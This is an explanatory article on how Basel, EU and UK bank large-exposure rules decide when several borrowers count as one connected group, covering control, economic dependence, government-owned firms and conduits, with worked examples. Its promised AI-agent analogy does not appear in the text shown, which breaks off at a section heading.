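# When Several Borrowers Count as One: Connected Counterparties in Bank Large-Exposure Limits, and What They Suggest for Capping AI Agents

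## Why do regulators limit what a bank can lend to one borrower?

A large-exposure limit caps how much a bank can lose when one borrower fails. Regulators set it as a percentage of the bank's capital, so a bank with twice the capital may lend twice as much to the same customer. The international standard comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from more than two dozen countries. The Committee's standards bind banks only when national authorities turn them into law, and those authorities may make them stricter. The current standard, *Large exposures*, covers every internationally active bank.

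Most of the rule is arithmetic, but deciding what counts as one borrower is difficult. A single business can be made up of dozens of companies, each a separate legal person that can take out its own loan. Two companies with different owners can also depend on each other so heavily that if either failed, the other would too. When borrowers must count as one, regulators call them a "group of connected counterparties". A counterparty is any person or company whose failure could cost the bank money.

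### Exposure and capital

An exposure is the rules' measure of how much a bank could lose if a counterparty failed. An ordinary loan counts at roughly its value in the bank's accounts. Bonds, shares and derivative contracts also count, as do promises such as a guarantee the bank has given or a credit line the customer has not yet drawn. The bank must add up all its exposures to each counterparty across its lending business and trading desks.

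A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts. Suppose a bank has made loans worth 10,000 and owes 9,000 to depositors and other lenders, so its capital is 1,000. If it loses 300 on the loans, its capital falls to 700 and the depositors lose nothing, but if it loses 1,100, it can no longer repay everyone.

Regulators recognise several grades of capital. Tier 1 capital absorbs losses while the bank keeps operating, whereas lower grades protect depositors only once the bank has failed. The Basel Committee argued in *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2013), its draft of today's standard, that the limit should be based on Tier 1 capital because the aim is for a bank to absorb the loss and stay open.

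Johnson Matthey Bankers, a London bank that failed in 1984, could not cover its losses on its own. According to Hansard (1985), the record of British parliamentary debates, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Nigel Lawson, put those losses at £248 million. The bank's capital, reserves and provisions covered £130 million. Its former parent company contributed £50 million, and the Bank of England, private banks and members of the London gold market covered the rest under a shared indemnity. Lawson told Parliament that the failure stemmed directly from "a number of large, related exposures".

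### What ordinary capital requirements leave out

Banks must already hold capital against their loans, and more against riskier ones, but a separate limit on lending to one borrower is still needed because of how the Basel Committee designed those requirements. The Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the version for banks that use their own estimates of risk. Some borrowers default every year, and a bank can forecast the average loss and cover it through interest and provisions. Capital covers unexpected losses, meaning those above the average. Supervisors require enough capital that the chance of unexpected losses exceeding it in a given year should be no more than one in a thousand.

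Doing this properly would require modeling the whole portfolio, because the risk a new loan adds depends on what the bank already holds. The Committee judged this too complex for most banks and supervisors. It decided that the charge for a loan should depend on that loan alone, so that a bank can work out each charge separately and add them up.

The shortcut of adding up gives the right total only if the portfolio consists of a vast number of tiny loans and only the state of the economy as a whole moves them together. In such a portfolio, losses specific to individual borrowers average out, by the law of large numbers. The Basel Committee concedes in the large-exposures standard that its minimum capital requirements "implicitly assume that a bank holds infinitely granular portfolios", which no real bank does.

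A research group that Klaus Duellmann of the Deutsche Bundesbank chaired for the Committee worked out what a single lump can do, in *Studies on credit risk concentration* (2006). The group simulated portfolios in which every borrower had a 1% chance of default and every loan was the same size, except for one that was ten times as large. It then calculated the loss that each portfolio would exceed with a probability of only one in a thousand:

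| Number of loans | Loss, as a share of the whole portfolio |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 18.6% |
| 100 | 12.8% |
| 500 | 9.8% |
| 3,000 | 9.5% |

In the first row, nine loans of one unit and one loan of ten units total nineteen units. The extreme loss of 52.6% is ten nineteenths of the portfolio, which is the loss when only the big borrower fails. A formula that treats each loan separately would require the same capital per unit lent in every row. It would also require the same capital for ten loans of €1 million to ten borrowers as for ten such loans to one borrower, provided the borrowers were equally creditworthy. A bank with a strong capital ratio may therefore still fail through one large exposure, as the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), which produces training material for bank supervisors, notes in *The treatment of large exposures in the Basel capital standards* (2018).

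On average, the formula misses more risk from concentration in particular industries than from large single borrowers. Duellmann's group estimated that, for a typical medium-sized or large commercial bank, large single borrowers add between 2% and 8% to the measured risk of the corporate loan book, while industry concentration adds 20% to 40%. Johnson Matthey Bankers also had a concentration broader than a single borrower. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Shock Waves Rock Financial Community* that the bank's business with Nigeria at one point came to $170 million, more than its net worth.

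The limit on lending to a single borrower is meant to ensure that no one borrower's failure can bring down the bank. If regulators had only wanted to measure average risk more accurately, they would probably have started with industries and countries. In *Measuring and controlling large credit exposures* (1991), its first guidance on the subject, the Basel Committee urged banks to spread their lending across sectors but thought rigid rules unwise, because sectors are hard to define and much depends on each bank's expertise.

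### The limits

Under the Basel standard, a bank's exposures to one counterparty, or to one connected group, must never exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital. For the bank with capital of 1,000, the limit is 250.

A stricter limit of 15% applies when both lender and borrower are global systemically important banks, the few dozen whose collapse could endanger the world's financial system. The Committee meant this limit to protect the system as well as the lender. When one such institution suffers heavy losses, investors wonder which others hold similar assets and which lent it money. In September 2008, many investors had this worry about the American insurer AIG because they believed several large institutions had bought protection against loan defaults from it.

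A bank must tell its supervisor about any exposure of 10% of Tier 1 capital or more, which the rules call a "large exposure". A bank with Tier 1 capital of 1,000 must therefore report a loan of 100. It must also report its twenty largest exposures, whatever their size. If it breaches the 25% limit, it must inform the supervisor immediately and correct the breach quickly.

The limit does not depend on how likely the borrower is to fail. The Basel Committee argued in 2013 that neither a borrower's credit quality nor how much the bank might recover in bankruptcy should affect how an exposure is measured. In ordinary risk management, a bank calculates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the exposure, and the share it would fail to recover. For a loan of 250 to a very safe company, with a 0.1% chance of default and a 40% loss if it defaults, the expected loss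 is 0.1. For the large-exposure limit, the same loan counts as 250, as would a loan of that size to a much riskier company.

The Committee had given practical reasons for this severity in 1991. A customer in difficulty will very probably draw on its credit lines before it fails, and in extreme cases collateral that looked solid often turns out to be worth little. Much of that caution remains in the present standard. A mortgage over a building does not reduce the exposure. An acceptable guarantee from a third party does, but the bank must then record the guaranteed amount as an exposure to the guarantor. The Committee was less strict about undrawn credit lines in the end. Its 2013 reasoning implied counting them in full, because a failing company will draw all the credit it can, but the standard in force applies the same conversion factors as the ordinary capital rules, with a minimum of 10%.

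The main exemption from the limit is for exposures to sovereigns, meaning governments, their central banks and public bodies that the capital rules treat in the same way. A bank may lend its own government more than 25% of the bank's capital, but must report the exposure once it reaches 10%. The Committee explained in 2013 that concentrated lending to governments belonged in a broader review of how the rules treat sovereign risk. It did not argue that governments are safe borrowers, which would have been inconsistent with ignoring credit quality everywhere else. Loans between banks that begin and end on the same day are also exempt, to avoid disrupting the payment system, as are clearing-related exposures to approved clearing houses.

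### From the 1991 guidance to the 2019 standard

The 25% limit is much older than the present standard and was not derived from a model. When the Basel Committee issued its guidance in January 1991, national limits generally ranged from 10% to 40% of capital. The Committee thought that a limit below 10% would be unrealistic, given the exposures many banks already had, and that one above 25% would loosen the rules in most countries. It settled on 25% as the upper limit, with exposures to be reported from 10%. Britain had already arrived at the same figure after the Johnson Matthey affair.

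The 1991 text was only advice on best practice, and by 2013 the Committee found that countries' limits ranged from 10% to 50% and that they defined capital and measured exposures differently. The financial crisis had also shown that banks did not always add up their exposures to the same counterparty consistently. The proposal of March 2013 was meant to end these differences. It based the limit on Tier 1 capital, or an even narrower measure, instead of total capital, which made the same percentage stricter. With a 25% limit, a bank with 1,000 of Tier 1 capital and 200 of lower-grade capital could lend one borrower 300 under the old guidance, but 250 under a Tier 1 limit. The proposal also halved the reporting threshold to 5%, to give supervisors earlier warning.

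The Basel Committee published the final text, *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* (2014), in April 2014. It kept Tier 1 capital as the base and returned the reporting threshold to 10%. The standard took effect on 1 January 2019 (FSI, *Large exposures standard*, 2022), which gave banks and regulators almost five years to prepare. It is now part of the Committee's consolidated rulebook.

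### Why a limit needs an aggregation rule

When Lawson announced the British 25% figure in 1985, Sir William Clark, a member of his own party, objected that it was far too high because a bank could commit its whole capital to four borrowers. Lawson answered that 25% was a general upper guideline, and that the supervisor would step in long before a bank reached that position. The Basel limit by itself still allows a bank with capital of 1,000 to have exposures of 250 to each of four borrowers. It guards against the sudden failure of one borrower and leaves the risk of several separate failures to the ordinary capital requirements and the supervisor's judgement. This works only if borrowers are counted correctly, because if the four are really one, a single failure could wipe out all of the bank's capital.

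Suppose a bank with Tier 1 capital of 1,000 lends 100 to each of four subsidiaries of the same parent company. Each loan is large enough to report but well below the limit of 250. If the parent fails and its subsidiaries fail too, the bank could lose 400, or 40% of its capital. Without a rule for adding the loans together, the bank could even lend each subsidiary the full 250. Setting up a company is cheap, so a business could split itself into ten companies and get ten limits.

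An aggregation rule closes this gap by specifying which amounts a bank must add together before comparing the total with the limit. Under the Basel standard, the four loans count as one exposure of 400, which is 150 over the limit.

The Basel Committee's rule rests on the principle that borrowers should be grouped together if the failure of one would very likely mean the failure of all. Borrowers form a connected group if they meet either of two tests. The first is a control relationship, in which "one of the counterparties, directly or indirectly, has control over the other(s)", typically a parent company and the subsidiaries whose votes it holds. The second is economic interdependence, in which one borrower's financial problems would mean that the others "would also be likely to encounter funding or repayment difficulties". A maker of car parts that sells nearly everything to one manufacturer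 may meet this second test even if the two companies have no common owner and neither holds shares in the other.

The phrase "as a result" narrows the second test considerably, because one borrower's trouble has to cause the other's. Two hotels that would both suffer from a bad summer do not meet the test for that reason alone. Their shared exposure to bad weather is a form of sector risk, which the Committee chose to leave outside the limit.

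Neither test was new in 2014. The 1991 guidance had offered supervisors a very similar pair as a model, taken from a European Commission recommendation of December 1986, and had noted that when banks get into difficulties, several of their large exposures often turn out to be related. But it gave little detail on how a bank should apply the tests. In 2013 the Basel Committee set out to supply that detail, with firm rules where it thought them possible and guidance elsewhere. It could set one clear threshold for control, at more than half of the voting rights, but it relied more on guidance for economic interdependence because one company can depend on another in too many ways for any rule to describe in full.

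## When does control make two borrowers one?

A bank first looks at voting rights to determine whether one borrower controls another. If one company holds more than half of the voting rights in another, the bank must treat the two as connected, however the owner uses those votes. American regulators start from a threshold of 25%.

People can also control a company without owning most of it, so the Basel Committee's *Definitions and application*, the chapter of its rulebook on connected counterparties, adds further tests. A bank must look for voting agreements, since a shareholder with 30% of the votes may command a majority through a pact with another who holds 25%. The bank must also look for power over the board, such as a right to appoint or remove most of the directors. The Committee counts this power even when a shareholder has no formal right to it. For example, someone with 40% of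 the votes may choose most of the board alone if thousands of small investors own the rest of the company and rarely vote.

The last test is influence over senior management, which may come from a contract. The Committee's example is a right of consent over key decisions. A bank should also consult recognised accounting standards, because accountants face nearly the same problem when they prepare consolidated accounts, which present a parent company and its subsidiaries as a single business. Only the majority-vote test is automatic, so for the others the bank has to decide how much influence is enough.

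### Why control spreads trouble

Companies with the same owner may fail together, even though a subsidiary does not normally owe its parent's debts. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules, explains why in *Guidelines on connected clients* (2026), first issued in 2017. A parent in trouble will very probably use its legally enforceable rights over a subsidiary to take out capital or cash, and the subsidiary may then fail as well.

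Suppose a parent company owes 300 that it cannot pay. Its subsidiary has 200 in cash and owes a bank 150. The parent uses its votes to make the subsidiary pay out the 200 as a dividend. The subsidiary can then no longer repay the bank, although nothing has gone wrong in its own business.

This explains how trouble passes down from parent to subsidiary, but not how it passes up. Some banks told the EBA that a parent will usually rescue a troubled subsidiary, which could weaken the parent. Still, a large company can often lose a small subsidiary and carry on. The control test therefore covers some pairs that do not strictly fit the Basel principle that the failure of one would very likely mean the failure of all. Accepting this to keep the test simple seems reasonable, since the limit exists for the worst case, which here is the failure of the parent.

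### Settled and possible control in EU law

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1728* (2024) contains the EU's binding version of the test and replaced part of the EBA's guidelines. EU and UK rules call counterparties "clients" and call clients that a bank must group together a "single risk".

The first test in Article 1 of the regulation is whether one company has to prepare consolidated accounts that include the other. If so, the two are a single risk. This makes most corporate groups easy to find, and banks seem largely to have automated the step, according to the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on the identification of a group* (2022), on which the Commission based the regulation. A subsidiary still belongs to the group even if an exemption lets the parent leave it out of the accounts, as may happen when it is too small to matter to the parent's investors.

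Some controllers do not prepare accounts of this kind. A person who owns five companies usually has no consolidated accounts, and a group with an American parent may follow American standards. For these cases the Commission wrote a second list. Control is settled if one party:

- holds a majority of the voting rights in the other;
- can appoint or remove most of its board; or
- can exercise a dominant influence over it under a law, a contract or the company's own articles of association.

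If none of this applies, a bank may still find control where one party can decide another's strategy or direct its activities, decide its important transactions, or coordinate the management of one or more companies. These powers are only indicators, and the list is open-ended. A hotel chain that manages a hotel under contract directs the hotel's activities, but may have no access to the owner's money. The power to decide important transactions looks more serious, because the Commission's example is the transfer of profits or losses, and the EBA fears a failing parent will do almost exactly that.

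The regulation's preamble is stricter than its articles on this point. The EBA wrote in its draft preamble that such powers "could be seen as" dominant influence. The Commission changed this to "should be considered as" but kept "may be deemed" in Article 1. Only the article is binding, and the EBA had insisted that the powers remain indicators. A cautious bank will probably group the clients anyway, because under the preamble, banks should also assume a single risk when they cannot tell which category a link belongs to.

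Banks persuaded the EBA to drop two indicators from an earlier draft. One was a blocking minority, a shareholding large enough to veto major decisions. The banks argued that control means being able to make a company act, not just to stop it from acting, and the EBA agreed that a blocking minority was weak evidence of control on its own. This is hard to reconcile with the Basel example of consent rights, but it fits the reason for the test better, because a veto can stop a company from paying out its cash but can't force it to. Someone with a strong veto might still demand money for their consent.

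The treatment of companies with two equal owners has also changed. The EBA's predecessor, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), treated both owners as controllers if they shared power equally. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the revised large exposures regime* (2009) gave the example of a bank with exposures of 50 to one owner, 70 to the other and 60 to their joint company. The bank had to form two groups, one of 110 and one of 130, each including the full 60. The EBA has since decided that joint control is a form of economic dependence, not control in the legal sense. A bank now checks whether one of the two owners actually dominates, and if neither does, it applies the economic dependence test.

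The results can also vary by country. EU accounting law lets member states define a corporate group in several ways, and the EBA accepts that banks may have to group similar clients differently depending on where the clients prepare their accounts. Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has had its own rules in force since January 2026. They also start from consolidated accounts, and use British company law's definition of a parent. For other clients, banks must decide whether the relationship is similar to that of parent and subsidiary. The PRA doesn't provide a list of indicators like the EU's, so British banks have to rely more on their own judgment.

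### When the parent borrows nothing

Two subsidiaries of the same parent do not control each other, so a bank that lends to both but not to the parent could argue that they are not connected through control. The Basel wording leaves some room for this argument because it requires "one of the counterparties" to have control. Banks and supervisors asked the EBA for guidance on the point.

The Commission closed the gap by treating companies in the same consolidated accounts as a single risk, even if the bank has no exposure to whoever controls them. The parent can take money out of both subsidiaries whether or not it owes the bank anything. If a bank with Tier 1 capital of 1,000 lends 150 to each of two subsidiaries and nothing to their parent, its exposure to the group is 300, which is over its limit of 250. The parent adds nothing to the total, and the bank does not report it as a member of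 the group.

A bank therefore has to know who controls its customers. Where the apparent owner is a shell company or a passive investor, the EBA expects the bank to trace control to the ultimate beneficial owner. The EBA declined to set a fixed rule for families. Two companies owned by a husband and wife may form a single risk, but the bank must examine the legal and economic links in each case.

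### How a bank can rebut the presumption

The Basel Committee allows a bank to show that control does not create a single risk, but only in exceptional cases. It mentions corporate governance safeguards as a possible ground and puts the burden of proof on the bank. In Britain, the PRA expects a bank that reaches this conclusion to send in its analysis.

When the EBA consulted on its guidelines in 2016, everyone who answered its question about exceptions gave at least one. Some pointed to private equity firms, which buy companies, run them for a few years and sell them. Such a firm is not liable for the debts of the companies it owns, and they are not liable for one another's. But the EBA's concern is that an owner in trouble will take money out of its companies, which it can do even without any shared liability. Others proposed an exception for owners who officially declare that they will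 not use their rights. That argument is weaker still, because the danger arises when the owner is desperate, and a desperate owner may break the declaration.

Joint ventures in which the minority shareholders must consent to all important matters are a better case. If the majority owner tried to take the company's assets, the minority would have good reason to refuse. But the EBA instead took up the example of the special-purpose company, which exists to do one narrow job. In a typical securitisation, a lender sells a pool of mortgages to such a company. The company pays for them by selling bonds, and repays the bonds from the homeowners' mortgage payments. The lender may have to include the company in its consolidated accounts even though the lender has no access to the mortgages.

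In the EBA's scenario, a parent A controls three special-purpose companies, B, C and D, and the bank has exposures to all four. For each of the three, the bank must examine at least the following:

- whether the company depends on A economically, or its credit quality tends to rise and fall with A's. Reliance on A for funding is a warning sign, and so are some of the reasons why accounting rules may keep the company on A's books.
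- whether the company is "bankruptcy remote", which means that A's creditors could not reach its assets if A became insolvent. The bank also checks whether the company's bonds are backed by debts that third parties owe, such as the homeowners' mortgages.
- whether the contracts separate the company's obligations from A's and ensure that someone will go on collecting payments and running the operation. The bank also looks at the protection built into the securitisation.
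- whether A and the company deal with each other at arm's length, on the terms that unrelated parties would accept.

The EBA supposes that B and C pass and D does not, but does not give the reason. D might, for instance, pay its bills with short-term loans from A. If A failed, D would lose its funding, however well the contracts protected its assets. Suppose the bank has exposures of 100 to A, 80 each to B and C, and 60 to D. If all four are in one group, the total is 320, over a limit of 250. If B and C are left out, A and D form a group of 160, and B and C are separate exposures of 80 each. The bank must still check B and C for economic dependence on each other and on A.

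The first item on the list requires more than the absence of contagion. Two companies' credit quality can move together because both hold mortgages in the same town, and the EU rules do not normally treat such a common cause as a connection. Within a control group, however, it may count against treating the companies as separate. Someone asked during the consultation on the 2022 draft what "correlation" meant here, and the EBA replied only that two variables move in the same direction. So a bank may have to prove more to treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate borrowers than it would for two companies with no control link.

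The PRA's list is nearly identical, but it says a bank "may" assess the items, while the EBA says a bank "should" assess at least all of them. The PRA's standard is no looser, since the bank must show there is no possible channel of contagion. Neither authority has approved any type of company in advance. The EBA wants a separate analysis for every ring-fenced borrower and warns that the answer may depend on national insolvency law.

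### Companies that a government owns

A government may own a railway, a power company and several banks. The ordinary control test would put them all in one connected group headed by the government, and a bank in a country with a large state sector could quickly reach its limit for that group. EU law therefore offers what the EBA calls an "alternative approach", which lets a bank form a separate group for each company the central government directly controls, as long as it includes the government in every group.

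Suppose a government controls companies A, B, C and D. A has two subsidiaries, A1 and A2, and B has two, B1 and B2. A bank with Tier 1 capital of 1,000 lends 100 to each of the four companies and 20 to each of the four subsidiaries. Its loans to the government itself usually do not count towards the limit, so the table leaves them out.

| Treatment | Groups, each including the government | Exposure |
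|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | A, B, C, D and all subsidiaries | 480 |
| Full split | A, A1, A2 | 140 |
| | B, B1, B2 | 140 |
| | C | 100 |
| | D | 100 |
| Partial split | A, A1, A2 | 140 |
| | B, B1, B2, C, D | 340 |

The bank is far over its limit of 250 under the ordinary rule, but well within it under the full split. The bank may also split off only some of the companies. Splitting off A alone, as in the table, leaves a group of 340, still too large, but splitting off both A and B would leave C and D together at 200. The bank cannot separate A1 from A, because the government controls A1 only indirectly, and it cannot treat ministries as separate borrowers, because they are part of the government. If A depends economically on B, the bank must also form another group for that link, excluding the government. The PRA allows the same approach and extends it to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern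 Irish governments.

One argument for this treatment is that contagion between state-owned companies is unlikely. In 2009 CEBS reasoned that their risks are normally unrelated, and that a government has no automatic duty to put more capital into one that fails. If it chose to, it could raise the money from revenues. One respondent to the EBA's consultation thought that this still held. The argument is reasonable for trouble that starts in one of the companies, because a failing railway is unlikely to bankrupt the state and so unlikely to bring down the power company.

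But the control test is mainly about trouble that starts with the owner. A government that has run out of money can take cash from the railway and the power company in the same week. Separate groups that each include the government account for the risk that its failure could bring down any one of the companies, but not the risk that it could bring down all of them at once. The EBA would not accept separate groups for a private owner's subsidiaries, even if the subsidiaries had nothing to do with one another.

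So the split is mostly a policy concession. The EBA describes it as "preferential treatment" and lets each bank choose whether to use it, which would be odd if the companies were separate risks. In 2022 the EBA classed it as an exemption that legislators had written into the main banking law. Governments can tax, and most fail less often than companies, so the concession may add little risk in normal times. It would matter most in a sovereign debt crisis. The Central Bank of Bahrain's rule *CM-2.6.3* (2022) goes further. It lets banks leave companies ungrouped when an exempt government controls them, without having to group each company with the government.

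## When does economic dependence make two borrowers one?

When neither of two borrowers controls the other, a bank must still test for economic interdependence, which EU rules call "economic dependency". The two count as connected even if only one depends on the other. For example, a small supplier may be unable to survive without its largest customer, while the customer would be barely affected if the supplier closed.

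A bank can usually find control in company accounts or share registers, but it often has to learn about economic dependence from its own loan officers. The EBA thinks automated procedures will rarely find these links, and accepts that two banks may reach different conclusions about the same borrowers. Regulators therefore give banks lists of situations to look for.

### The seven Basel criteria

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires banks to consider at least seven criteria:

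1. One borrower gets 50% or more of its gross annual receipts from the other, or does 50% or more of its gross annual spending with it. The Committee's example is the owner of a building and a tenant who pays a significant part of the rent.
2. One borrower has guaranteed the other's debt, or is liable for it in some other way, and would probably default if it had to pay. A builder with savings of 50 who guarantees a friend's loan of 200 may be in this position.
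3. One borrower sells a significant part of its output to the other and could not easily find other customers. A factory might make seats that fit only one manufacturer's trains.
4. Both borrowers expect to repay their loans from the same source, and neither has another independent income that would cover its loan. Two companies might each own half of a toll bridge and live entirely on the tolls.
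5. One borrower's financial problems would probably make it hard for the other to repay in full and on time. A wholesaler that has sold most of its stock to a shop on credit may miss its own loan payments if the shop pays late.
6. The insolvency or default of one borrower would probably go together with that of the other. A hospital company and a caterer that works only in its hospitals could easily fail together.
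7. Both borrowers get most of their funding from the same source and could not find another if it defaulted. Two car-leasing firms might both borrow mainly from one finance company.

The criteria on repayment trouble and linked default mostly repeat the definition of interdependence, so they serve as a catch-all for links that the other five miss. The linked-default criterion is also loosely worded. Two hotels' defaults can be "associated" because both had a bad summer, although the Basel definition requires one borrower's trouble to cause the other's. The European Commission's 2024 regulation avoids this ambiguity by requiring that one borrower's insolvency be likely to "result in" the other's.

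### The EU and UK lists

Article 2 of the Commission's regulation lists eleven circumstances. The PRA's list, in force since January 2026, has eight, with a separate passage on shared funders. Both lists are open-ended, so a bank may have to group borrowers because of a link that is on neither list.

| Link between the borrowers | Basel | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts or spending | 50% or more | A significant part, if hard to replace | As in the EU |
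| Guarantee | Guarantor would probably default | Guarantor would probably have financial problems | As in the EU, plus partners liable for a partnership's debts |
| Output sold to one buyer | A significant part, if hard to replace | As in Basel | As in Basel |
| Debts between the borrowers | Not listed | A significant part of receivables or liabilities | As in the EU |
| Same source of repayment | If neither has other sufficient income | As in Basel, if also hard to replace | As in Basel |
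| Joint liability to the bank | Only within the guarantee criterion | Listed | Listed, with spouses and co-borrowers as examples |
| Same main funder | If no alternative exists | If hard to replace | In a separate passage |
| Unified management | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Mostly the same board members | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Same majority owners | Not listed | Listed | Common owners or shareholders |
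| Failure of one would probably bring down the other | Defaults likely to be associated | Listed | Part of the general test |

Debts between borrowers are a sensible addition, because if most of a company's assets are unpaid invoices to one customer, that customer's failure could ruin it. The EU regulation doesn't require the customer to be hard to replace in this case, probably because finding a new customer wouldn't recover what the old one owes.

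The EU and UK lists use "a significant part" where Basel uses 50%. A fixed percentage is easier to apply, but it fits some borrowers badly. Suppose a printing company gets 40% of its receipts from one publisher and has a profit margin of only 5%. If the publisher fails, the printer will probably be in serious trouble even though it is below the threshold. A farmer who sells 60% of the harvest to one mill is above the threshold but may be able to sell to another mill within a week.

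The EBA proposed a threshold of "at least 50%" in 2016. It dropped the idea after more than half of those who answered the question worried that it would trigger grouping automatically. It raised the matter again in its 2022 consultation on the draft regulation. Eight of the thirteen respondents had concerns, and one pointed out that banks might not assess dependencies below the threshold. Four saw merit in a more precise definition of "significant part", some for the sake of consistency. The EBA left the phrase undefined but suggested 50% as a starting point for a bank's investigation. This is probably the best use of the number, since a bank can look at those cases first and still assess dependencies below 50%.

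A guarantee connects the guarantor to the borrower because the borrower's failure triggers the claim. The EBA also considered connecting unrelated borrowers who share a guarantor, even where no single claim could make the guarantor fail. Almost all respondents opposed this. They thought simultaneous claims were unlikely and noted that small countries have few guarantors to choose from. The EBA left the case out because the Commission had proposed making banks count guaranteed loans as exposures to the guarantor instead. The limit on exposures to the guarantor would then cap the total.

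The lists also differ in legal force. Under the EBA's 2017 guidelines, a listed situation was a sign of likely dependence, and the bank then weighed the circumstances. Under the regulation, borrowers in any of the listed circumstances "constitute a single risk" unless the bank can show, in an exceptional case, that they do not. Three respondents complained in 2022 that this could group borrowers automatically. The EBA replied that a regulation is by nature stricter than guidelines, and that a bank can always present evidence that borrowers are not a single risk. The PRA still tells banks only to "consider" the situations on its list.

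### Shared managers and owners

The EU's last three circumstances concern who runs and owns the borrowers. Companies form a single risk if they have unified management, if mostly the same people sit on their boards, or if the same people hold the majority of votes in each.

The rule on shared owners covers some cases the control test misses. Suppose two sisters each own half of three companies. Neither has a majority, but together they hold all the votes in each company. The EBA added this circumstance in 2022 to cover people like them, who may act together without sitting on any board. In the EBA's scenario with two equal owners, the bank must group both owners and all three companies together if it cannot rule out that the owners depend on each other. One respondent wanted a softer phrase than "cannot be ruled out", but the EBA kept it because the burden of proof is on the bank.

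It is less obvious how shared directors spread financial trouble. A company does not lose money just because one of its directors also sits on the board of a failing company. One respondent to the EBA's first consultation argued that if shared personnel alone created dependence, EU accounting law would not let member states decide whether such companies must prepare consolidated accounts. In 2022, another respondent asked what further conditions would make companies with shared board members economically dependent, and the EBA named none.

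The best reason to count companies with the same managers as one borrower is probably the one behind the control test, that people who run two companies can take money out of the healthy one to save the other. Shared management would then be closer to control than to dependence on a customer or supplier. The EBA files it under dependence because the EU definition of control requires something like a parent and a subsidiary, and two companies with the same managers may have no parent.

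### When a borrower can find a replacement

Under the Basel Committee's rule, a bank need not group two borrowers with a very close business relationship if it can show its supervisor that the dependent one could overcome its partner's default by finding other partners or funding "within an appropriate time period".

The EU regulation is more exact, treating a borrower as dependent if it cannot replace the relationship "in a timely manner without incurring excessive additional costs". The Commission defines excessive costs as costs, or lost revenue, that could trigger repayment difficulties. The EBA takes "timely" to mean soon enough to avoid funding or repayment difficulties, a stricter standard than one respondent's suggestion of soon enough to avoid bankruptcy. Britain's PRA asks whether one client can "easily replace" the other, a phrase the EBA used before the regulation.

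Suppose a company owns one warehouse and lets it to one tenant for 10 a month. The company pays the bank 6 a month on its loan and has 30 in cash. If the tenant fails, the outcome depends on how quickly the company finds another and at what rent:

| Time without a tenant | New rent per month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | The company uses 18 of its cash and then covers its loan payments again. No connection. |
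| 18 months | 8 | The cash runs out after 5 months. Connection. |
| 3 months | 5 | The company has 12 left but now loses 1 a month, so the cash runs out a year later. Connection. |

The tenant provides all of the company's receipts in each case, so the 50% criterion alone gives the same result every time. In the first row, the company earns less than before, but the EBA accepts lower profit margins as long as the borrower can still repay. It also lets a bank consider other ways the borrower could cope, such as cutting costs or moving into other markets.

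Many ordinary businesses stay out of connected groups because they could replace the supplier or customer they depend on. Respondents told the EBA in 2017 that small firms such as franchisees, hauliers and farmers often rely on one larger supplier or customer, and that banks might have to treat a whole franchise chain as a single risk. The EBA answered that a firm that can easily find a replacement is not connected. Others had pointed to projects that sell everything to one buyer under contracts that allow for a replacement if the buyer fails. A power station, for example, may have only one customer but sell a product many others want.

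Banks have to judge replaceability in advance, and they may be too optimistic. A warehouse is easy to let when business is good, but large tenants often fail when their whole industry is doing badly and new tenants are hardest to find. A careful bank would therefore estimate how long it would take to find a new tenant in a bad year, and what rent that tenant would pay, although the rules do not spell this out.

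### When borrowers share a funder

Two borrowers that never trade with each other may still depend on the same lender. If that lender fails and they can't replace it, both may run out of money. The Basel and EU criteria apply only where the shared lender provides most of each borrower's funding.

The EBA and the PRA do not treat borrowers as connected merely because they raise money in the same market. They also do not count a borrower's dependence on its lender if it is stuck with that lender because its own credit is poor, since this problem would exist even if the lender were sound. In the EU, a bank need not search for outside funders that its clients share, but it must use the information it has.

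Sometimes the shared lender is the bank that has to apply the limit. Many small firms borrow only from their local bank. The EBA observes that they often do so because they value the personal relationship. If sharing a lender connected these firms, the bank would have to treat much of its loan book as one borrower. In one of the EBA's scenarios, a bank is the sole lender to three customers but does not have to group them, because they could normally borrow elsewhere.

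The result is different for certain companies that a bank sets up. A conduit is a company that buys assets such as car loans or unpaid invoices with money it raises by selling investors short-term notes, called asset-backed commercial paper. The notes fall due before the assets have paid out in full, so the conduit must keep selling new notes to repay the old ones. The bank that sponsors the conduit provides a liquidity line, which is a promise to lend it money if investors stop buying.

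Suppose a bank with Tier 1 capital of 1,000 provides liquidity lines to three conduits, and each line counts as an exposure of 120, well below the limit of 250. The EBA and the PRA require the bank to group the conduits if they could not easily replace it as their source of liquidity, because all three are likely to draw on their lines at the same time. The combined exposure is 360, which is over the limit. The quality and variety of the conduits' assets make no difference, because investors may leave even if the assets are performing well.

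Several respondents asked the EBA to drop this rule. They mainly objected that a bank may disregard its own insolvency when it measures how much it could lose on others, so it should not be the link between its own borrowers. They also pointed out that investors provide most of a conduit's funding and that the bank's line is only a fallback. In their view, the conduits' real link was the commercial paper market, and the rules exclude sector risk. Some added that the rule would make it harder for banks to finance ordinary businesses through securitisation.

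The EBA agreed that a bank may disregard its own insolvency, but said it was concerned about a bank that is still open but in difficulty. Investors buy a conduit's notes partly because they trust the sponsor. If they begin to doubt the sponsor, they may withdraw from all of its conduits at once, and the sponsoring bank must then provide a lot of money when it has little to spare. Conduits with other sponsors would not be affected, so the conduits are linked by their sponsor rather than by the market. The EBA did concede two points, removing the use of the same investment adviser and similar underlying assets from its list of warning signs.

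The EBA's answer on the commercial paper market is convincing, but the rule takes the large-exposure limit beyond its purpose, which is to contain the loss when a borrower fails. Here, the trouble starts with the bank, and the immediate danger is a shortage of cash. The bank may get most of its money back if the conduits' assets are sound. The EBA describes this as a liquidity risk that could cause or worsen the bank's difficulties. Grouping the conduits limits that risk, though a liquidity rule could do so more directly.

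### How serious must the trouble be?

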